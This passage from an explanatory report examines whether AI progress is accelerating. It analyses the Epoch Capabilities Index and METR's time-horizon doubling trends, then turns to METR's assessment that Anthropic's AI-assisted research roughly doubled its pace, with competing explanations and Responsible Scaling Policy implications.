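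But progress in non-reasoning models may have sped up as well. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. Over the following year the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The early scores are uncertain by several points, so the flat first year may be partly noise. If it is real, progress began to speed up before reasoning models arrived, so they cannot fully explain the speedup.

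Epoch AI is also cautious about what caused the faster pace. Over the same few months, developers let models use more computation when answering, relied more on reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. The index cannot separate the effects of these changes or show whether the faster pace will last, which depends on whether the gains from cheap reinforcement learning were temporary.

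### Mathematics, programming and other work

The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of mathematics and programming. Developers have targeted both fields, and both are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

A high index score also does not guarantee useful work in an ordinary job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on the ECI, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is consistent with the trend, because a model can improve quickly and still fall short of a fixed standard. But even if models start improving twice as fast on the index, they may not improve twice as fast at work an employer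 would pay for.

The choice of benchmarks could create an apparent acceleration. If Epoch AI adds many hard mathematics and programming tests just as developers begin to train models for those subjects, the index will give more weight to the areas improving fastest. Its slope could then rise even if other abilities improved no faster than before. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML fits this explanation, but it fits Epoch AI's explanations equally well.

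### Are all index points equal?

A deeper objection is that capability has no natural unit, so even a perfectly balanced set of benchmarks may show which of two models is better without showing by how much. Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year for two years and then by 15. The table converts the same scores to two other scales. One doubles with every 5 points, roughly as METR's time horizon did with the ECI when Epoch AI launched that index. The other counts each point above 130 as half a point.

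| Year | Original index | Doubles every 5 points | Points above 130 count half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114 | 0.11 | 114 |
| 1 | 122 | 0.33 | 122 |
| 2 | 130 | 1 | 130 |
| 3 | 145 | 8 | 137.5 |
| 4 | 160 | 64 | 145 |

All three columns rank the models in the same order. On the original index, progress is linear with one change of pace. On the doubling scale, it is exponential, growing threefold a year at first and then eightfold. On the last scale, progress is almost perfectly steady, with no change of pace.

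The statement that progress became twice as fast therefore assumes that a point gained at 150 is the same gain in ability as a point gained at 120. The ECI gets this spacing from its S-curve, which counts an improvement from 50% to 73% on every benchmark as equal to one from 73% to 88%. Nobody has shown that these are equal gains in ability. A different S-shaped formula could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

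This matters when comparing reasoning models with non-reasoning models, because their scores barely overlap. Leading non-reasoning models rose from 126 to 138 points, and leading reasoning models from 137 to 162. If points above 137 were easier to gain, reasoning models would seem to improve faster even if the underlying rate of progress had not changed.

Epoch AI accepts that the absolute slope means nothing, but argues that a change in slope still indicates faster or slower progress. It writes that, in theory, a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this restates the assumption in dispute.

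A better reply is to measure the gains in effective compute. If each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points, then twice as many points a year means twice as many doublings a year, however many points a doubling adds. At Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 4.5 points per doubling, a pace of 8 points a year means that effective compute grows 3.4-fold a year, and 15 points a year means 10-fold. The average in *Rosetta Stone* works out at about 2.8 points per doubling, which gives roughly 7-fold and 40-fold. With either figure, going from 8 to 15 points a year multiplies the number of doublings per year by 1.9.

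The reply works only if each doubling of compute adds the same number of points at every level. The evidence on this is thin. In the three LLaMA families that *Rosetta Stone* used, a doubling added about 3.0, 3.3 and 2.0 points. The lowest figure is for the newest and most capable family, though the researchers trust that figure least. If points do become harder to gain with compute as models improve, the true speed-up in 2024 was more than twofold. But all of these models scored below 130, so they don't show how much a doubling adds at the levels that reasoning models have reached.

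The jump in 2024 is easier to defend than the change of slope, because it can be measured in months. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and no non-reasoning model reached that score until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Rescaling the index would not change this lead of more than five months, although choosing different benchmarks could.

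## Curve fits to the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures AI in hours of human work, which avoids the arbitrary points of a capability index. The horizon doubled about every seven or eight months from 2019 to 2023, and about every three and a half months after that. A single speedup fits these figures well, but the newest measurements are too uncertain to rule out further, gradual acceleration.

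### How METR computes a time horizon

METR begins by timing how long people take to complete tasks. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One 3-second task is to pick out a particular type of file from a list of four. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, and write a program that does it. An 8-hour task is to speed up a program for testing financial trades so that it runs 30 times as fast.

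Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that took one person 1 hour and another 4 hours counts as a 2-hour task. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

These people were new to each task. When METR tried the method on problems in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code. A 2-hour task is therefore one that takes a skilled newcomer two hours.

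Each AI then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results for each AI, similar to the ECI's but with human time as the measure of difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β (beta) measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%, which is h × 4^(−1/β).

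If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, the AI has a 91% chance of completing a 4-minute task, 80% for a 12-minute task, 50% for a 1-hour task and 20% for a 5-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons, and that both horizons doubled at almost the same pace.

The logistic curve is a convenient choice and does not explain why AI fails. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both this curve and one in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time a human needs. On its problems, which combine mathematics and programming, the two curves ranked the models similarly and gave time horizons of the same order of magnitude.

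A 2-hour horizon means that an AI is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The AI usually takes less time than that. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The success rate is an average, and it varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

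To estimate the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line.

### The estimated doubling times

METR announced the method in March 2025 and estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. The revised paper gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. METR noted that o3 was already above the long-run line, a possible sign of faster progress since 2024.

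METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table compares the doubling times on the two suites, with 95% intervals where METR gave them.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
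| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run doubling time did not change, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. Press reports often quote a doubling time of about four months, which matches the trend for models since 2023. Since 2024, the doubling time on the revised tasks was just under three months.

Part of the apparent speed-up came from the change of tasks. On the new suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This lowered the start of the trend line and raised its end, making it steeper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the two suites share 155 tasks, so the results from the second do not independently confirm those from the first.

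METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. It presented results for public models and added tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time was about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

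### One break or continuing acceleration?

In the January figures, the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later. Continuing acceleration would produce this pattern, but so would a single speed-up, because periods that start earlier include more of the slow years. For example, if the horizon doubled every 7 months in 2023 and every 3.6 months in 2024 and 2025, the average doubling time over the three years would be 4.3 months, or 131 days, which is METR's figure for models since 2023.

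A more direct check is to compare successive periods. The horizons below come from METR, with GPT-6 Astra's taken as 40 hours.

| Models compared | Time horizon | Between releases | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 2 seconds to 3.6 minutes | 57 months | 8.4 months |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.6 minutes to 1 hour | 15 months | 3.7 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 hour to 5.3 hours | 9 months | 3.7 months |
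| Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra | 5.3 hours to about 40 hours | 10 months | 3.4 months |

Task length began growing more than twice as fast around the end of 2023, and then the pace hardly changed. If each doubling since November 2023 had taken 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times in the last three rows would be about 4.6, 3.3 and 2.5 months.

The table depends on which version of GPT-4 is used as the dividing point. The March 2023 version had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, so the leading horizon barely moved for the rest of that year. Using that version changes the first two rows to 7.3 and 5.6 months, which makes the table look more like a gradual acceleration. The last two rows, which are the best evidence that the pace has been steady recently, stay the same.

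The final row depends heavily on a rough estimate of GPT-6 Astra's horizon. An error of a factor of two is quite possible for tasks this long. If the horizon were 80 hours, the time per doubling would be 2.6 months, almost exactly what the accelerating curve predicts. If it were 20 hours, the time per doubling would be 5.2 months, and progress would seem to have slowed.

Other comparisons also favour a steady pace after the break. METR found that an exponential fitted its data much better than a hyperbolic curve, though the test used only models up to March 2025. Epoch AI's later comparison of eight curves favoured separate lines for reasoning models and other models. In August 2025, GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* considered this strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*.

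Growth in the horizon has not returned to its old pace either. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee calculated that the old trend implied a leading horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about twice that in September. So by then, this measure did not show the slowdown that some forecasters expected once reinforcement learning became expensive.

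### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

METR estimates the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to 50%, which requires tasks that the AI usually fails. The best models now solve most of the longest tasks in the 228-task suite, so the data contain little information about that length for these models.

In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The revised task suite narrowed the interval to between about 3 and 12 hours, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described that suite as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

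In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR thought the results were consistent with a model roughly on trend, but without an upper limit on ability, the test could hardly have detected a model far above the trend.

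A model's horizon can also depend heavily on a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time. One or two more successes on these tasks would raise a model's horizon considerably. Many of the tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning problems, which AI companies were already training their models to solve.

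Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are another source of error. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

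The doubling time is more stable because many errors affect all models equally. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be too, and the line on the logarithmic plot would move up without becoming steeper. An error that grows with task length is more serious, because newer models' horizons depend on the longer tasks. If researchers overestimate the human times for only the long tasks, steady progress will look like acceleration. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, their faster times would have the opposite effect. ErnestScribbler could not test for that with the public data.

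### Equal multiples are not always equal steps

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a flexible curve f:

ln(chance of success / chance of failure) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

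Here α (alpha) represents the AI's ability, and f converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian required only that f never fall as tasks get longer. The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

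They also fitted the curve to four-fifths of the task families at a time and used it to predict results on the rest. The curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual AIs the difference was within the margin of error, and for the strongest ones the two methods gave nearly the same results.

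The table shows how a flat stretch can make the trend curve. In both columns, the AI's ability rises by the same amount every four months. In the last column, going from 2-minute to 32-minute tasks takes no larger an increase in ability than a single doubling does elsewhere.

| Month | Every doubling equally hard | Flat from 2 to 32 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 4 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
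| 8 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 12 | 4 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 16 | 8 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 128 minutes |
| 24 | 32 minutes | 256 minutes |

A line fitted to the last column gives a doubling time of 2.5 months if the fit starts at month 8, and 4 months if it starts at month 12. An analyst would see progress speed up and then slow down, although ability grew steadily.

The flat stretch probably explains little of the break around 2024, although the leading models crossed it at about that time. METR's straight-line method uses an AI's results on every task, so a flat stretch in one part of the range has a limited effect on its estimates. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's published horizons followed their estimates of ability almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. So METR's chart may be a better record of ability than of time horizons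 in the strict sense. The horizon also kept doubling every 3.7 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, when it was already above the flat stretch.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their result matters more for future measurements, because nobody knows how difficulty increases with length for tasks much longer than 30 hours. Even if ability grows at its usual pace, the horizon could rise sharply if difficulty increases slowly, or stall if it increases quickly.

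### Does the curve have to bend upward?

One argument for superexponential growth follows from the definition of the time horizon, which is the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to 50%. If an AI could do every task a human expert can do, however long, its success rate would never fall that low, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential is finite at every date, so if AI ever becomes that capable, its horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

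Lifland and Jurkovic argued that as tasks get longer, each further increase in length requires fewer new skills, so that the planning skills needed for a task of weeks also suffice for one of months. If they are right, the bend could come much earlier. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) offers some support, since it found that agents often struggled more with long sequences of actions than with the skills for single steps.

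Agents have also become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues examined a sample of 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its failures, compared with 2 for o1. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 failures, up from 8 for GPT-4, though the tasks it failed were harder.

The argument from infinity does not establish when the curve must bend. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon of 40 hours would reach 80,000 hours, the length of a 40-year career, after 11 doublings, or a little over three years. No expert completes a longer task alone, so by about the start of 2030 a plain exponential could cover everything one person can do. In practice, that horizon would hardly differ from an infinite one.

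Human experts would not have infinite horizons on METR's tests either. An infinite horizon requires succeeding at least half the time on tasks of every length, which METR's professionals probably could not do. On the two sets of longer tasks in the original paper, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, and METR used only the successful attempts to set the length of a task. An AI with the same success rate would therefore have a finite horizon.

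Mistakes can also keep growth exponential indefinitely. Suppose an AI has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is its horizon, the length of task it finishes half the time. The horizon doubles each time the error rate halves, so if the error rate halves every four months, the horizon doubles every four months, however long the tasks become. The horizon becomes infinite only if the error rate falls to zero or the AI learns to repair every mistake.

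Real failures do not fit that picture well. When the same AI attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that METR's curve would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent. This suggests that many failures happen because the AI cannot do something the task requires, and fewer because of random slips. The trend in task length could therefore bend upward if long tasks mostly require the same skills as shorter ones, or slow down if they require rare skills that AI has had little chance to learn.

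METR's definition of a task makes the second possibility more plausible. METR does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them separately. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system. Each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand, so dividing the work into short pieces is not enough.

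Even an upward bend would not show that AI itself was improving faster, because f might become flatter for the longest tasks. To find out, researchers would have to compare the horizon with the ability α or another measure, such as effective compute.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's long tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, so fast progress on them may not extend to work that depends on judgement. The November update therefore included several open-ended tasks related to AI research.

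In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The evaluation designs were nevertheless improving. According to Faisal, METR rated the work of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. These ratings have no unit, so they cannot show whether judgement is improving exponentially, faster or more slowly. They also cover only a few tasks.

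The weakness also appears outside evaluation design. On an open-ended research task in June, Claude Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's trend implies.

In a 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar pace on them. METR later found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, with horizons of very different lengths. But these comparisons mostly used tasks with checkable answers. Kwa and colleagues scored even the messier tasks automatically, and METR found that performance dropped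 substantially when people judged the whole result instead.

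## METR's investigation of faster progress at Anthropic

In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the company's own trend. Anthropic tracks its progress with the AECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that also covers unreleased models. A line through its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview followed Opus 4.6 by two months and scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend.

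*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found the gain equivalent to a rise in METR's 50% time horizon from about 12 hours to 87 in two months, or almost three doublings. METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours.

People who followed the scores disagreed about whether the faster pace would last. One high score could be a fluke, and Anthropic had been behind on the ECI before, so it might only have caught up. The new model also cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large. In that case, Anthropic had brought forward later gains, and it could not keep enlarging its models that quickly. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, scored only 1 point above the old trend line. But Opus 4.7 belonged to a smaller family of models, and Anthropic had probably done much of the work on it before its researchers could use Mythos Preview.

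Staff at Anthropic also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that this would require AI to be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. He considered this very unlikely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

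### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found its evidence on this question weak. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, but METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

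That autumn, METR looked for such a speed-up inside the company. The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also provided separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Much of the assessment therefore depends on Anthropic's own measurements.

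METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was urging the industry to slow down. Evidence of fast progress could help with both aims, which is one reason an outside assessment was useful.

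The public can check only part of that assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. METR also said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine them. Full publication would have let outsiders weigh the evidence, but it might not have settled the question.

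### The estimated speed-up

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with clear instructions and answers. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment agreed with this conclusion. The main public evidence for it is the AECI.

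| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to March 2024 – October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The index had been rising by about 15 points a year. It then rose by about 29 points in one year, so Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate.

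METR gave two possible reasons for the 1.4, the most awkward figure in the table. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then and mean the true speed-up is closer to 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so that including the rivals' models distorts the comparison. The published data do not show which explanation is right. Simulations of a similar test on the ECI showed a doubling of pace 38% of the time when the pace had not changed. The index alone would therefore be modest evidence, and METR's confidence in a figure near 2 depends partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

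METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic is now improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without its help the pace would still be about 1.2 times the old one.

METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

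### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Whether progress has sped up by slightly less or slightly more than a factor of two has practical consequences for Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. In Cotra's summary, Anthropic reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and when AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

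Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI that still fell short of a doubling. According to *AI hallucinating misleading information*, the same report showed capabilities already growing faster than linearly. The private version was less definite that the speed-up was below a doubling. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

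METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's findings that it already had.

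None of these estimates is precise enough to decide the matter. An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish a ratio of 1.97 from one of 2.03. A rule that depends on one exact ratio will always allow this kind of dispute, and Anthropic knows more about the ratio than anyone who might challenge it.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She begins by arguing that if AI doubled the overall pace of progress, researchers must have become much more than twice as productive.

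If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the pace of software progress is proportional to

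(labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

If compute keeps growing as it did before, doubling the speed of software progress requires 4 times the labour, and tripling it requires 9 times as much.

Finally, faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's normal growth in staff and compute had been just enough to offset the increasing difficulty at the old pace. At the new pace it is no longer enough, and AI has to make up a shortfall that grows every month. Cotra estimates that after several months the labour uplift needed is perhaps 10, though it could be substantially more or less.

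A tenfold uplift in this sense is much more valuable than ten times the staff. It is as if every researcher could fit ten days of reading, thinking and talking into each day. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring more people, no matter how many.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to Cotra's figure. This is weak support, since METR had warned in its May review that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. Kwa (2026) instead used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, on standard economic assumptions and if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with this analysis. Even if it is right, it establishes only a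 minimum uplift, which is well below 10.

The growth equation makes it possible to check how quickly the required uplift rises. Suppose that software used to become three times as efficient each year and now improves twice as fast, which means ninefold a year. After t years, it is 3^t times as efficient as it would have been. If β is 1, research has become 3^t times as hard, so total research effort must be 2 × 3^t times the old level. Labour has an exponent of one half, so the uplift must be the square of that:

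labour uplift needed = (2 × 3^t)² = 4 × 9^t

The table also includes one case where ideas get harder to find half as quickly (β = 0.5) and another where software improves three times as fast as before.

| Months at the faster pace | Twice as fast, β = 1 | Twice as fast, β = 0.5 | Three times as fast, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 27 |
| 6 | 12 | 7 | 81 |
| 12 | 36 | 12 | 729 |

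In the first case, the uplift reaches 10 after five months, which fits Cotra's estimate if AI became the main cause of the acceleration during 2026. But a full year at the faster pace would require a 36-fold uplift, three times what the staff report. The last column is not credible. Either ideas get harder to find more slowly than β = 1 implies, or something besides AI labour has contributed substantially.

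### Why the effect might compound

By default, Cotra expects better models to speed up researchers further, and those researchers to then produce better models sooner. Naively extrapolating from this gives superintelligence within a year, much earlier than most outside researchers, including the *AI 2027* team, had projected. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months. According to Mowshowitz, however, Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly METR tested each one.

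In the first case in the table above, the uplift must grow ninefold a year just to keep software progress at twice its old pace. Software also grows ninefold a year, so AI labour would grow just fast enough if it increased in proportion to software. This is the loop with r = 0.5, which settles at double the old rate according to the 1/(1−r) result. Researchers at Anthropic could therefore report a higher uplift every few months while the pace of progress stayed the same.

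With β = 0.5, the uplift needs to grow only threefold a year. AI labour that kept up with software would then more than offset the increasing difficulty, and progress would keep accelerating. So Cotra's extrapolation depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find at Anthropic, which can't be determined from METR's published figures.

### Did the gains from reasoning models arrive late?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) explained METR's findings differently in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. The leading ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Separating the scores by company shows that OpenAI, which then led the field for a while, accounted for most of this acceleration. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by about the same factor, and the change is visible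 even in the public ECI.

Each company's rate of progress thus doubled once. If AI agents had caused a second acceleration, nostalgebraist would expect the leading models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not. Nobody attributes OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, because agents were too weak in 2024. Anthropic's doubling may therefore also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic perhaps adopted later than OpenAI.

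The public scores are consistent with this. The leading ECI score kept rising by about 15 points a year until September 2026, with no second bend. Google DeepMind, whose AI also writes most of its code, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up. If AI agents were enough to double a company's pace, we might expect to see the effect at more than one company.

A company can use more compute for reinforcement learning and less for pretraining while its total grows as before, so METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster does not refute nostalgebraist. METR saw separate data for the two stages and could have noticed such a shift, but what those data showed is not public.

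Both explanations could also be partly right. METR thinks that other causes mattered more in late 2025, when nostalgebraist dates the change. Cotra interprets METR as believing that a mixture of causes started the acceleration and that AI is now most of the reason it has lasted. Reinforcement learning could have been part of the original mixture.

If the acceleration depended on reinforcement learning being inexpensive, it should weaken as that training takes up more of Anthropic's budget, but not necessarily if it depends on AI research labour. Anthropic has now caught up with OpenAI, so if its models keep improving at the pace METR estimated and it releases them promptly, the leading public score will start rising faster too.

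### How much credit belongs to research compute?

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts METR's estimate of the speed-up but disputes AI's share. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, computing power for testing those ideas becomes more valuable, and Anthropic has a strong reason to provide more of it. Tadepalli uses a model from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

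(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI multiplies labour by K and Anthropic also multiplies research compute by K. Software progress then becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. Measured in doublings, AI supplies 55% of the increase and compute supplies 45%. Dividing the 80% that METR attributes to AI in the same proportions gives 44% for AI itself and 36% for research compute. The remaining 20% comes from other causes.

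METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from the compute used for experiments. It also reported no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next year, but Tadepalli thinks that is because Anthropic can buy more. One researcher told METR that staff were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post.

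Extra compute may add less than the model assumes if it gets more expensive, since Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them away from training and customers. By the figures in the summary, AI's share of the joint effect would rise from 55% to 80% only if the cost of additional compute went up about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Anthropic may also have been slow to move chips into research. That would raise AI's share to 80% only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe of a company that depends so heavily on how it allocates compute. Giving labour a greater weight would also raise AI's share, but AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests that labour's weight is not especially large.

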